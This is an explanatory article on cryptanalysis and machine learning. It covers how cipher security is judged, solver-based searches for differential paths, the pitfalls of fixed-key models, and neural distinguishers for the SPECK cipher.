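# Using AI to Test Cryptography, and Cryptography to Check AI

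## How the security of a cryptographic scheme is judged

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret, proving who sent it and detecting whether anyone has changed it. Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks that break a cryptographic scheme faster than its designers claim is possible. For decades, human specialists did this work with computers as calculating aids, but machine learning, solver programs and language-model agents now do part of it. Researchers also use cryptographic proofs to check claims about AI systems. Both kinds of work rely on how cryptographers judge whether a scheme is secure.

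### Keys, ciphers and signatures

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, so that only someone with the right key can turn it back. The key is a string of bits. Everything else about the method is normally public, so the secrecy of the message depends on the key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against an adversary who knows its combination.

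In a symmetric cipher the same key encrypts and decrypts, so the two parties must share it in advance. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed under the name Rijndael. Web browsers, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and bank cards all use it, according to *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021). Its smallest version, AES-128, has a 128-bit key and encrypts 128 bits (16 bytes) at a time. It arranges the 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid and puts them through ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows of the grid, mixes the bytes within each column and combines the result with a round key computed from the secret key, except that the last round skips the column mixing. The cipher's strength comes from repeating these steps, none of which is hard to undo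 alone.

In a public-key scheme, the owner publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. To sign a message, the owner computes a digital signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the owner and that the message is unchanged. The three most important families are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers; elliptic-curve schemes, which rely on the difficulty of a problem about points on a curve; and lattice schemes, which rely on the difficulty of problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

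### What counts as a break

A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations. Trying every key of AES-128 takes up to 2^128 encryptions, roughly 3.4 × 10^38. RSA needs much longer keys for the same level, because factoring a number is far quicker than guessing its factors one by one. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* lists RSA with 3,072-bit keys at the same security level as AES-128. Because the definition depends on the best known attack, a scheme's security level can fall when someone finds a better one.

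The figure for AES-128 has hardly changed. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first key-recovery attack on all ten rounds, with a computational complexity of 2^126.1. As Mouha explains, the attack still searches exhaustively and saves work by recomputing only some of the rounds, so whether it lowers the security level arguably depends on what one counts as an operation.

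Besides time, an attack needs data, meaning encrypted blocks that the attacker has to obtain, and memory to work in. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, describe an attack on seven rounds, devised by a language model in 2026, that takes around 2^90 time but needs 2^105 plaintext blocks. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that just streaming that many blocks at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years.

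An attack model specifies what information the attacker can obtain. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker sees only ciphertexts. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has the matching plaintexts but did not choose them. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the plaintexts and obtains their encryptions. A scheme can resist one kind of attack and fail under another. Rivest's 1991 survey *Cryptography and Machine Learning* describes such a case, a signature scheme by Michael Rabin. Forging a signature from the public key alone is provably as hard as factoring, but an attacker who can get the signer to sign some specially constructed messages learns the factors and breaks the scheme.

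For AES, the gap between known-plaintext and chosen-plaintext attacks can be calculated. In *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks*, Sun, List and Zhang (2026) examine an attack on seven-round AES-128 that looks for pairs of plaintexts differing only in 64 particular bits, whose ciphertexts differ only in 32 particular bits. Each such pair rules out the key guesses that would imply a pattern inside the cipher that four rounds of AES can never produce. The attack needs about 2^72 of these pairs. Two random plaintexts meet the first condition with probability 2^−64, and their ciphertexts meet the second with probability 2^−96. Since 2^d plaintexts form about 2^(2d−1) pairs, the attack requires 2d − 1 = 72 + 64 + 96, so an attacker with random known plaintexts needs about 2^116.5 of them. An attacker who can choose plaintexts makes them differ in the right places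 from the start, and the best attack of this type then needs only 2^104.9, about three thousand times fewer.

A claim that a cipher is "broken" is hard to interpret without knowing the attack model, because a stronger model can make a sound cipher look broken. Mouha lists an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256, the version with 256-bit keys, with a complexity of 2^99.5. It assumes that the attacker sees encryptions under several secret keys with a known mathematical relation between them. Against a single random key, the best attack on the full AES-256 that the same review lists has a complexity of more than 2^254.

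Attacks also differ in what they achieve. Key recovery obtains the secret key, while a distinguisher only tells the cipher's output apart from random data better than chance. When NIST called for AES candidates, one criterion was how closely a cipher resembled a random permutation, that is, a random reshuffling of all possible blocks. This standard is demanding because distinguishing is the least an attacker can do. As Bellini, Hambitzer and Rossi (2022) point out in *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, anyone who can recover the key can imitate the cipher, and anyone who can imitate it can recognise it. A cipher with no distinguisher is therefore also safe from key recovery.

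A distinguisher can rely on a very slight departure from randomness. *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern among groups of four blocks that occurs with probability 2^−250.4 in seven-round AES and 2^−253.4 in a random permutation. To detect this eightfold difference, an attacker needs 2^126.2 blocks, more than a quarter of all possible blocks, and even then succeeds only about 78 percent of the time. The distinguisher reveals nothing about the key, but it matters to cryptanalysts because a distinguisher for the middle of a cipher is often the core of a key-recovery attack, in which the attacker guesses enough of the key to strip off the outer rounds and checks whether the pattern appears.

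The choice of seven rounds in these examples is deliberate. A reduced-round cipher is a weakened version that repeats its inner step fewer times, and analysts attack such versions to estimate how close the full cipher is to being broken. Mouha defines the security margin as the number of rounds beyond those needed to resist the best known attacks. Leaving aside near-exhaustive searches, AES-128 has a margin of three. Cryptanalysts reached seven rounds in 2000, with an attack that required almost every possible block. The comparison that Sun and colleagues drew up in August 2026 still stops at seven, though the attacks now need far fewer resources. The margin is a rough gauge, and Mouha warns against reducing a cipher's security to any single figure. But trust in AES depends on evidence such as the failure to reach an eighth round in a quarter of a century.

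### Assumptions, track records and competitions

Nobody has proved outright that any of these schemes is secure. For public-key schemes, cryptographers can often prove that if a certain mathematical problem has no efficient solution, then no efficient attack breaks the scheme. This unproved condition is called a hardness assumption. NIST expects a future quantum computer running Shor's algorithm to break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes by solving the problems they rely on. A move is under way to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist quantum attack.

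Many post-quantum schemes use lattices and assume that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. The problem is to find a secret list of whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ from many equations of the form a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + e = b, where all arithmetic wraps around at some number q. The coefficients a and the results b are public, while e is a small, secret random error that is different in each equation. School algebra would be enough to find the list if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method, quantum or otherwise, for solving the equations with errors when the parameters are suitably large.

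AES lacks even a conditional proof of this kind. Its designers could show that it resists certain known techniques, and the rest of the case for its security is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. Their failure is evidence only if many of them attacked the same cipher and had a reason to succeed. Public competitions help create these conditions. NIST called for AES candidates in 1997 and asked for comments on the first round in 1998, the second in 1999 and the draft standard in 2001, according to NIST's timeline. Full specifications were open to everyone, including rival teams with a strong motive to find flaws. In a later contest, for ciphers that suit small devices, NIST received 57 submissions in February 2019, accepted 56, kept 32 after four months and named ten finalists in March 2021, using public feedback and its own review. Scrutiny continues after a winner is chosen.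 NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) commits the institute to a formal re-evaluation every five years.

Failed attacks are evidence of a scheme's security only where people have looked. More than thirty years ago, in their original work on differential cryptanalysis, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir suggested a way to turn chosen-plaintext attacks into known-plaintext ones. Sun and colleagues found that the idea had gone essentially unexplored since. The best known-plaintext key recovery on AES-128 had stood at six rounds for over a decade until they developed the idea and reached seven. Their result does not make the full cipher less safe, but it shows that the six-round limit, which had seemed to come from the cipher itself, was partly due to a lack of attention. Automated search might be expected to do well on such neglected ideas because it does not tire.

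### Learning and code-breaking

Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, called machine learning and cryptanalysis "sister fields". A cryptanalyst knows the general system, which has one function for each key, and tries to identify the function in use. A learning algorithm tries to identify a target function in a class of possible functions from its behaviour. The secret key corresponds to the target function, and the key space to the class. A known-plaintext attack resembles learning from examples that someone else supplies, while a chosen-plaintext attack resembles learning by queries, in which the learner picks an input and receives the answer.

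What protects a cipher is usually the computation needed to find the key, not a lack of data. Claude Shannon's "unicity distance" estimates how much ciphertext is enough to determine the key. It equals the randomness of the key, in bits, divided by the redundancy of the language, in bits per letter. With the redundancy of 2.3 bits per letter that Rivest gives for English, about 56 letters of ciphertext are enough in principle to determine a 128-bit key.

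Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined this idea precisely in 1984. In a pseudorandom function family, each function is specified by a short key and quick to compute, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish a randomly chosen member from a truly random function, even if the algorithm chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The three researchers showed how to build such a family from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert.

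It follows that no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function. Suppose a learner could, after seeing many inputs and outputs, guess one output bit on new inputs with 60 percent accuracy. When tested on an unknown function, accuracy near 60 percent would suggest that the function is pseudorandom, while accuracy near 50 percent would suggest that it is truly random, since a random function's past outputs carry no information about new ones. The learner would therefore be a distinguisher, which the definition rules out. In the 1984 paper that founded computational learning theory, Leslie Valiant concluded that if good cryptography exists, some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned efficiently.

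Michael Kearns and Valiant later extended this to much simpler functions, including small logical formulas and threshold circuits of constant depth, which resemble neural networks with a fixed number of layers. An efficient learner for any of these classes, even one that predicts only modestly better than a coin toss, would solve a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard, such as inverting RSA. Goldwasser summarized this relationship on a lecture slide as "Bliss for Crypto is a Nightmare for ML". Learning with errors (LWE), for example, is a learning task that has to stay infeasible for the cryptography based on it to be secure.

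Every successful learning algorithm is also a possible attack. Rivest considered a cipher that encrypts each bit by combining it with a secret function of the preceding ciphertext bits. An attacker who learns to approximate this function with 99 percent accuracy can read 99 percent of the message without the exact key. Designers should therefore avoid functions from classes known to be learnable. Rivest presented these attacks as speculative and suggested in passing that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, might also be useful in cryptanalysis.

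The theory applies only in a limited way to a real cipher such as AES-128, because its theorems concern families whose keys can grow without bound, and AES-128 has one fixed key length. The requirement that "no efficient algorithm" can break the scheme also covers far more than learning from examples. It has to hold against a neural network trained on plaintexts and ciphertexts, and also against a person or program that studies the published design and finds a shortcut. A learner that reliably predicts a cipher is therefore enough to show that the cipher is insecure, but a learner's failure rules out little beyond attacks that use the same method.

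### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography also lets people check a claim without trusting whoever makes it. The prover makes the claim and supplies evidence, and the verifier, who usually has less computing power, checks that evidence. In an interactive proof, the verifier sends unpredictable challenges that the prover must answer. Such a proof needs completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim only with tiny probability. It is a zero-knowledge proof if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Many of these proofs begin with a commitment, a short value that fixes some data without revealing it.

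A Sudoku puzzle and numbered cards can illustrate all of this. The prover wants to convince a friend that she has solved the puzzle without giving the solution away. She lays one card face down on each square, which commits her to an answer. The friend then picks one of 28 checks at random: any of the nine rows, nine columns or nine boxes, or the clues printed in the puzzle. For a row, column or box, she gathers the nine cards, shuffles them face down in plain view and turns them over, and the friend checks that they show the digits 1 to 9. For the clues, she turns over only the cards on those squares. A real solution always passes, but a false one fails at least one of the 28 checks, so a cheat survives a round with probability at most 27/28. Repeating this for 380 rounds, with the cards laid out afresh each time, reduces that probability to about one in a million. The solution stays secret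 because the friend sees only shuffled digits and clues he already had.

On a computer, a hash function can take the place of the face-down cards. It condenses data of any length into a short value, and NIST requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given value, or two inputs that yield the same one. Publishing the hash of a file combined with a long random string commits the publisher to the file and, in practice, reveals nothing about its contents. The cards hold the prover to her answer physically, but a hash does so only as long as nobody finds two inputs with the same value, which is one more hardness assumption. A SNARK condenses the evidence for an entire computation into one short message that a verifier can check quickly, with no back-and-forth.

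## Solver programs that search for attack paths

Differential cryptanalysis, which Biham and Shamir published in 1990, depends on finding a likely route for a small change through the rounds of a cipher. These routes are hard to find by hand but fairly easy to describe to a computer, so cryptanalysts now leave much of the search to general-purpose solver programs.

### Following a difference through a cipher

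The attacker encrypts two plaintexts that differ in chosen bits and predicts how the difference changes. The difference has a 1 wherever the two blocks disagree and a 0 wherever they agree. A round key flips the same bits in both blocks, so the difference stays the same and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. Steps that only move or combine bits change the difference predictably. S-boxes, which are fixed substitution tables such as the one AES applies to each byte, introduce uncertainty because the same input difference can produce several output differences, depending on the input values. An analyst can count how many input values lead to each output difference.

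In the recent doctoral thesis *Automation of Differential Cryptanalysis through Constraint Programming and Machine Learning*, Brunelli works through a cipher small enough to follow on paper. The cipher encrypts 16 bits at a time. Each round adds a key, sends the four groups of four bits through identical S-boxes and then rearranges all 16 bits.

One path starts with the difference 0b00, written in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. Only the second S-box receives a difference, which makes it "active", and it turns the difference b into 2 for 8 of its 16 possible inputs. The rearrangement moves the one differing bit to the third S-box, so the difference is now 0040. That S-box turns 4 into 6 for 6 of its 16 inputs, and the rearrangement then produces 0220. The two-round path therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. In a third round, each of the two active S-boxes turns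 2 into 5 with probability 3/8, which lowers the path's probability to 27/1024, or about 1 in 38. A random permutation would produce any particular output difference about once in 65,535 pairs.

An attacker can use such a path as the distinguisher in a key-recovery attack. If it covers every round but the last, the correct guess of the last round key should reveal the predicted difference far more often than wrong guesses. The attack requires a small multiple of 1/p pairs, where p is the path's probability, so a more likely path requires fewer pairs.

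### Turning the search into a constraint problem

Choosing the most likely step at every S-box does not always lead to the best path, because a less likely step may leave fewer active S-boxes later. Trying every path soon becomes impractical. Even the 16-bit cipher has 65,535 starting differences, and a single S-box can turn the difference b into any of five others.

In 1994 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a search that discards most of these paths early. His method, a form of branch and bound, works up from short versions of the cipher to longer ones. Suppose the best five-round path found so far has probability 2^−20, and no three-round path has a probability above 2^−9. A partial path with probability 2^−12 after two rounds can reach 2^−21 at best, so the program drops it and all its continuations. When no partial paths are left to explore, the best path found is optimal.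 However, a fast version of the search needs skilled programming for each new cipher.

With a solver, the analyst only has to describe the problem. For the 16-bit cipher, the variables are the bits of the difference, 16 entering the S-boxes in each round and 16 leaving them. One set of constraints limits each S-box to the pairs of input and output differences in its table that can occur, and another links each bit that leaves a round to its position in the next. At least one bit must also be 1, since otherwise the best solution would be two identical plaintexts, whose difference stays zero with probability 1. The goal is to find the most likely path. Because sums are easier to handle than products, analysts give each step a weight equal to −log₂ of its probability and minimise the total. A step with probability 1/2 has weight 1, a step with probability 3/8 has weight about 1.415, and the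 three-round path above has a total weight of about 5.245.

Solvers differ in the form of description they accept. A SAT solver takes only true-or-false variables and clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. For example, it takes four clauses to state that one bit is the difference of two others, one for each wrong combination. Since a SAT solver only decides whether a solution exists, the analyst asks for a path below a certain weight and lowers the limit until no such path exists. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) minimises a quantity directly, subject to linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Constraint programming is more general and can accept a table of permitted combinations directly.

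No type of solver is always fastest. In *Cryptanalysis of Gleeok-128* (2025), one calculation over five rounds took less than a second with MILP and about 46 seconds with SAT, but the paper suggests that SAT might be better for an earlier stage of the search. Solvers can also use Matsui's cut-offs. In *Accelerating the Search of Differential and Linear Characteristics with the SAT Method*, Sun, Wang and Wang added them as extra clauses and found the best paths for every round of several lightweight ciphers (ciphers designed for small devices).

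Writing the solver's input is difficult and error-prone, according to Solnon and fellow researchers, whose tool Tagada generates it from a description of the cipher. CLAASP, a newer library that Brunelli also describes, generates SAT, MILP and constraint-programming versions of the same search.

### The bound for AES

MILP entered this field in 2011, when Mouha, Wang and colleagues, in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, proposed a coarser model than the one above. It has one variable per byte, which is 1 if the two encryptions differ in that byte and 0 if they agree. The AES S-box never creates or removes a difference, and the row shift only moves bytes around, so neither needs an inequality. Column mixing does. If any of the four bytes entering it differ, then at least five of the eight bytes entering and leaving it must differ. With x for the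 bytes going in, y for those coming out and a helper variable d that is 1 whenever the column carries a difference, the constraints are

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ ≥ 5d, and d ≥ each of the eight variables.

The objective is to minimise the number of active S-boxes. The four-round model has 145 inequalities, including one that forbids an all-zero solution. The solver took less than half a second to find that at least 25 S-boxes must be active, a figure the designers of AES had already proved by hand. One pattern that reaches this minimum has 1, 4, 16 and 4 active S-boxes in successive rounds. A single differing byte spreads to a column of four. The row shift moves those four bytes to different columns, and mixing spreads the differences over the whole grid. In the best case for the attacker, the next mixing reduces each column to one differing byte.

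For any nonzero input difference, the AES S-box produces a given output difference with probability at most 4/256, or 2^−6. Multiplying 25 of these maximum probabilities gives 2^−150, so no path through four rounds can have a higher probability. An attacker who obtained the encryption of all 2^128 possible blocks could form 2^127 pairs with a given difference, and the expected number of pairs that followed the path would be at most 2^−23, or about one in eight million.

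The bound covers every starting difference and every route, including those no analyst has thought of. It is also conservative, because the model lets every S-box turn any difference into any other with the highest probability, which may not be possible in a real path. But the bound applies only to single paths, and it relies on multiplying probabilities as if the S-boxes behaved independently. Mouha and colleagues also point out that attacks typically extend a few rounds beyond the path, and they advise designers to add rounds to allow for this.

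### When a search finds nothing

Other programs look for good paths without trying to cover all of them. Hill climbing starts from one candidate, makes small changes and keeps those that improve it. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines the better ones and alters them at random. Either can find a useful path, and the attack works the same however the path was found. If the search fails, though, a good path may still exist. Hill climbing stops when no small change helps, even if a far better path lies elsewhere, and a genetic algorithm stops when its user decides to end the run. A solver that finishes its search and answers "no" has shown that no path satisfies its constraints.

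This guarantee takes a great deal of computation. Sun, Wang and Wang compared searches on SPECK, a family of lightweight ciphers. For SPECK32, the smallest member, their solver found provably best paths for up to 22 rounds, the full cipher. For SPECK128 it reached nine rounds, while a 2016 search that gave no guarantee had found a path for 19. *Finding New Differential Characteristics on SPECK Family* (Kurahara, Sakamoto and Isobe, 2025) extended the proven results for SPECK128 to 11 rounds, about a third of the full cipher.

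A solver that keeps track of what it has excluded can provide a useful bound even if it doesn't finish its search, whereas a heuristic search that finds nothing provides no such bound. Mouha and colleagues recall an analysis of the hash function SIMD in which the solver never found the best path but established a lower bound on the quantity it was minimizing. This took a month of computing for the larger version of SIMD.

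### Rounds that are not independent

A solver's proof is only as reliable as its model, and the weakest part of the usual model is that it multiplies probabilities from one round to the next. In *Differential Cryptanalysis in the Fixed-Key Model*, Beyne and Rijmen give a simple case where this fails completely, a function whose second step undoes the first, so that every difference comes back unchanged. With the small S-box above, multiplication gives the path b → 2 → 3 a probability of 1/16, although it can never happen, and gives b → 2 → b a probability of 1/4, when the true figure is 1/2.

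Round keys help break up such connections. If they were random and independent, multiplying would give the correct average over all keys for a large class of ciphers. But an attacker faces one fixed key, and real ciphers compute all their round keys from it. Cryptanalysts therefore also assume that nearly every key behaves like the average, which is called the hypothesis of stochastic equivalence.

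*Mind Your Path* (Peyrin and Tan, 2022) tested this on published paths for two lightweight ciphers, SKINNY and GIFT. An active S-box turns one given difference into another only for certain input values, which restricts its output values. If an S-box in the next round also works only for certain input values, the key added between them must turn an allowed output of the first into an allowed input of the second. In one SKINNY path, one such condition requires a four-bit piece of the key to be 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, a or b, and another requires the same four bits to be 4, 5, 6, 7, c, d, e or f. No key satisfies both, so the path has probability zero.

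Of the 43 SKINNY paths checked, 21 were impossible for every key and only one worked for at least half of all keys. Only one of the 15 GIFT paths was impossible. Some of the remaining paths are more dangerous than their stated probability suggests, but only for a minority of keys. One 13-round SKINNY path with a stated probability of 2^−55 works for about one key in 16, and for those keys its probability is 2^−51.

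The consequences for published attacks can be serious. Beyne and Rijmen found that the best published key-recovery attack on a shortened version of the cipher RECTANGLE did not work, but they could repair it for certain weak keys. Forgery and collision attacks on KNOT, a candidate in NIST's lightweight cryptography competition, relied on paths with probability zero.

Ordinary models cannot detect these conflicts because they track differences but not values. *MIFA* (2026), a framework that uses MILP to improve attacks based on hardware faults, leaves out round keys, as is standard, because they do not affect differences. If such a model has no solution, the path is impossible, but finding a solution does not prove that the path is possible.

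Analysts can put the missing values back. Peyrin and Tan added some of the key conditions to a constraint-programming model, which then rejected a published ten-round path and found a similar one that works for about an eighth of the keys. *AutoDiVer*, by Nageler, Ghosh and colleagues, uses a SAT solver to check a path after another program has found it. It includes the full S-box and the computation of the round keys. It showed that only 2^111 of the 2^128 keys make one path through the cipher Midori64 possible. The tool handles one path at a time, and its running time is hard to predict.

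### Many paths and other attacks

An attacker usually sees only the input and output differences. Any path between them works, so the attack depends on the sum of all these paths' probabilities, which can be far larger than the probability of the best path. The AES bound of 2^−150 does not limit this sum. Solvers can list paths with the same endpoints and add up their probabilities, but there are often too many to list.

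This also means that an attack may still work even if one path is impossible. Peyrin and Tan experimentally tested parts of two impossible SKINNY paths, fixing only the differences at the two ends. For one path, 782 of 1,040 random keys produced no suitable pair among 2^34 pairs, while the other 258 did, by other routes. For the second path, none of 1,040 keys produced a suitable pair among 2^32.

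How paths add up can depend on the key. Canteaut and Fruchon (2025) explain in *Understanding Unexpected Fixed-Key Differential Behaviours* that many weak paths may all work for the same keys and strongly reinforce one another, or may each need different keys and never combine. They use this mechanism to explain unexpected behaviour in the ciphers Midori64 and Scream that persists over any number of rounds and that a designer who averages over all keys would miss.

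Some attacks do not need a likely path through the whole cipher. The seven-round attack on AES described earlier uses a pattern that four rounds can never produce, so a low maximum probability does not protect against it. Linear cryptanalysis, which looks for statistical relations between plaintext, ciphertext and key bits, needs a separate model and can give a different result. For the stream cipher Enocoro-128v2, which has 96 rounds, Mouha and colleagues showed that 38 rounds were enough against differential attacks, but their bound for linear attacks required 61.

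A boomerang attack joins two short paths, one through each half of the cipher. The attacker encrypts a pair of plaintexts with a chosen difference, changes both ciphertexts by a second chosen difference, has the results decrypted and checks whether the first difference returns. Each path has to hold twice. Two rounds of AES have at least five active S-boxes, so a two-round path has a probability of at most 2^−30. If all the events are independent, two such paths, each used twice, give a probability of at most 2^−120 over four rounds, about a billion times the limit for a single four-round path.

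Brunelli extended Tagada to search for boomerangs automatically. The same assumptions about keys and rounds apply here, but researchers have paid less attention to checking them for boomerangs than for single paths, according to an abstract that the International Association for Cryptologic Research circulated in March (IACR, 2025).

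## Neural networks trained on cipher data

A solver works from a description of the cipher, without using encrypted data. A neural network can instead be trained on examples of the cipher's output, adjusting its parameters until it can tell them from random data. For a long time, few cryptographers expected this to work on a modern cipher. In a 2015 edition of his textbook *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier wrote that neural nets do well where there is structure to learn, but not in the "seemingly random world of cryptography". Gohr (2019), in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, quoted that remark before presenting a small network that outperformed the best conventional distinguishers for a well-studied cipher.

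### A classifier for SPECK32/64

The cipher was SPECK32/64, the smallest of the SPECK family that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. It encrypts 32-bit blocks in 22 rounds with a 64-bit key, treating each block as two 16-bit halves. Each round rotates the left half by seven places, adds the right half to it as a 16-bit number, and XORs the sum with a 16-bit round key to get the new left half. (XOR gives 1 wherever two bits differ.) The round then rotates the old right half by two places and XORs it with the new left half to get the new right half. Only the addition is hard to follow, because a carry can change several bits at once.

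Gohr, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, turned the search for a distinguisher into a classification task. Each example consists of two ciphertexts. In half the examples, the two plaintexts differ in one chosen bit (a difference of 0040/0000 in hexadecimal), and in the other half they are unrelated. The network sees only the 64 ciphertext bits and a label for "real" or "random". It trains on ten million examples, going through them 200 times. *SoK: 5 Years of Neural Differential Cryptanalysis*, by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, describes how Gohr used a million separate examples to pick the best version of the network and several further sets of a million to measure its accuracy.

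The network arranges the 64 bits in four rows of 16, one row for each half-block, so that bits in the same position share a column. One layer combines the bits within each column, up to ten blocks of further layers combine neighbouring columns, and the last layers produce a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or more counts as "real". The network has about 100,000 parameters, which is tiny by modern AI standards.

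For comparison, Gohr computed how often the chosen input difference leads to each of the roughly four billion possible output differences. This difference distribution table adds up all the paths between two differences, so it is a much stronger baseline than the single best path, though it still treats the rounds as independent. Gohr used it to classify a pair as "real" if its output difference was more likely than chance. According to the notes to Gohr's code, *deep speck*, computing the table for up to eight rounds takes about 300 days of processor time and 70 gigabytes of memory. After a few minutes of training on one graphics card, the network outperformed the table at five, six and seven rounds.

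| Rounds of SPECK32/64 | Accuracy of the difference table | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent. At eight rounds, ordinary training failed completely. Gohr solved this by first training the network on an easier version of the task, using a difference likely to occur some rounds into the cipher, and then retraining it on the full eight rounds with a hundred times as many examples.

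A classifier with 51.4 percent accuracy is still useful to an attacker who can ask for many pairs. Suppose it is right 51.4 percent of the time on real and on random pairs alike, and the attacker counts how many of n independent pairs it labels "real". The expected count is 0.514n for the cipher and 0.486n for random data, so the attacker sets the threshold halfway, at 0.5n, which is 0.014n from each. The count has a standard deviation of about 0.5√n, and a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations to one side of its mean with probability 5 percent. Keeping both error rates at 5 percent therefore requires 0.014n = 1.645 × 0.5√n, or n ≈ 3,450. At the seven-round accuracy of 61.6 percent, about 48 pairs are enough. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the advantage over guessing, so each further round requires far more pairs than the last. Adding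 up the network's scores, which also reflect how certain it is, would work somewhat better than counting labels.

### From scores to a key

The simplest key recovery uses the network like any other distinguisher. The attacker undoes the last round with each guess of that round's key, and the right guess should produce the highest scores. The attack can also cover an extra round at the start, because SPECK's first round key enters only after the addition. The attacker can therefore calculate which plaintext pairs will have the desired difference after one round, whatever the key is. With these two added rounds, a seven-round distinguisher supports an attack on nine rounds.

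Gohr ran this nine-round attack 1,000 times with 64 chosen plaintext pairs each. The correct key ranked first in 35.8 percent of the trials with the network's scores, against 13 percent with the difference table. Its average rank among the 65,536 candidates was 52 with the network and 264 with the table, so a lead of two and a half percentage points in accuracy improved the average rank fivefold.

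To reach eleven rounds, Gohr put an ordinary two-round differential path in front of the network. Only some plaintext pairs follow that path, and the network cannot use the rest. The attack therefore uses "neutral bits", plaintext bits that an attacker can flip in both halves of a pair without affecting whether it follows the path. Flipping these bits turns one pair that follows the path into a batch of pairs that do.

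The other addition was a faster way to search for the key. When the attacker undoes only a single round, a guess with one or two wrong bits leaves the data partly intact, and the scores fall by an amount that depends on which bits are wrong. A wrong key can therefore give information about the right one, though cryptanalysts often assume it can't. Gohr measured in advance how much the scores fall for different wrong bits. The attack tests a few keys, uses these measurements to work out which keys would best explain their scores, and tests those next. If some candidates score well enough, it repeats the procedure for the round before, and it outputs both round keys once the scores there are also high.

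The previous best attack on eleven rounds, which Itai Dinur published in 2014, took about 2^46 encryptions and 2^14 chosen plaintexts. Gohr's attack used a similar amount of data but took about 2^38 encryptions, or 15 minutes on average on one thread of a desktop processor. Gohr estimated the speedup at roughly 200 times. The same code also attacks twelve rounds, and each run takes about twelve hours on a four-core PC and succeeds about 40 percent of the time.

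Much of this attack was human work. Gohr stated that the learning task, the overall attack design and the extension of the network to more rounds all came from manual cryptanalysis. Later attacks have divided the work in the same way. Gerault and colleagues list a practical attack on 13 rounds and a key recovery on 14, both by Zhenzhen Bao and co-workers, who improved the classical path and the neutral bits as well as the networks. The 14-round attack leaves a security margin of eight of the cipher's 22 rounds.

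### What the network had learned

The difference table already covered every output difference, so Gohr's network had to be using information beyond the difference. Gohr confirmed this by XORing the same random mask into both ciphertexts of a real pair, which leaves their difference unchanged and destroys all other information. Without retraining, the five-round network could still tell masked pairs from unmasked ones 70.7 percent of the time.

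In 2021 Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, found most of the answer. They retrained the network on differences alone, and its five-round accuracy fell to 90.6 percent, about the level of the table. They then took pairs that the original network had scored above 0.9, decrypted them by one and two rounds with the true keys, and examined the differences. Two rounds back, certain bits of the difference were almost always the same. About 88 percent of all pairs that start with the chosen difference match this pattern after three rounds, and the network labelled more than 99 percent of those pairs "real" after five.

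The network cannot decrypt, but anyone can compute part of SPECK's previous round from a ciphertext. XORing the ciphertext's two halves and rotating the result gives the previous right half without the key. The previous left half depends on the key and on carries in the addition. The values of the two ciphertexts in a pair narrow down those carries in ways that their difference alone does not.

The team then built a distinguisher that uses no machine learning. For each pair, it undoes the last round under all 4,096 settings of the relevant key bits, looks up the likelihood of each resulting difference in a table and averages the results. The team built the table from the same ten million pairs that Gohr's network used. The distinguisher's accuracy was 93.0 percent at five rounds, 78.8 percent at six and 60.3 percent at seven. At five rounds, it classified 97.6 percent of pairs the same way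 as the network. The team estimated that it also needed slightly less computation than the network.

So the network had learned a sharper form of differential cryptanalysis and had not revealed a new kind of weakness. Still, in minutes it had learned to use the ciphertext values in a way that specialists had overlooked for six years, even though many of them had attacked the cipher. The remaining gap of about a point at seven rounds also had a conventional explanation. According to Gerault and colleagues, Bao and co-workers later traced it to correlations between bit values in modular addition and wrote explicit rules that improved the difference tables.

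### More rounds, richer inputs

An updated version of the review, *Survey: Six Years of Neural Differential Cryptanalysis*, counted 238 works that had cited Gohr by February 2025 and examined the 71 on neural distinguishers. By then, researchers had tried the method on about twenty ciphers and related designs, using many kinds of network. The networks usually work only on versions with far fewer rounds than the full cipher. For SPECK128, the largest version of SPECK, the best network that Gerault and colleagues list in the earlier edition covers ten of 34 rounds, with 59.3 percent accuracy. The best they list for Ascon, the winner of NIST's lightweight cryptography competition, covers four of twelve rounds, with 50.7 percent accuracy.

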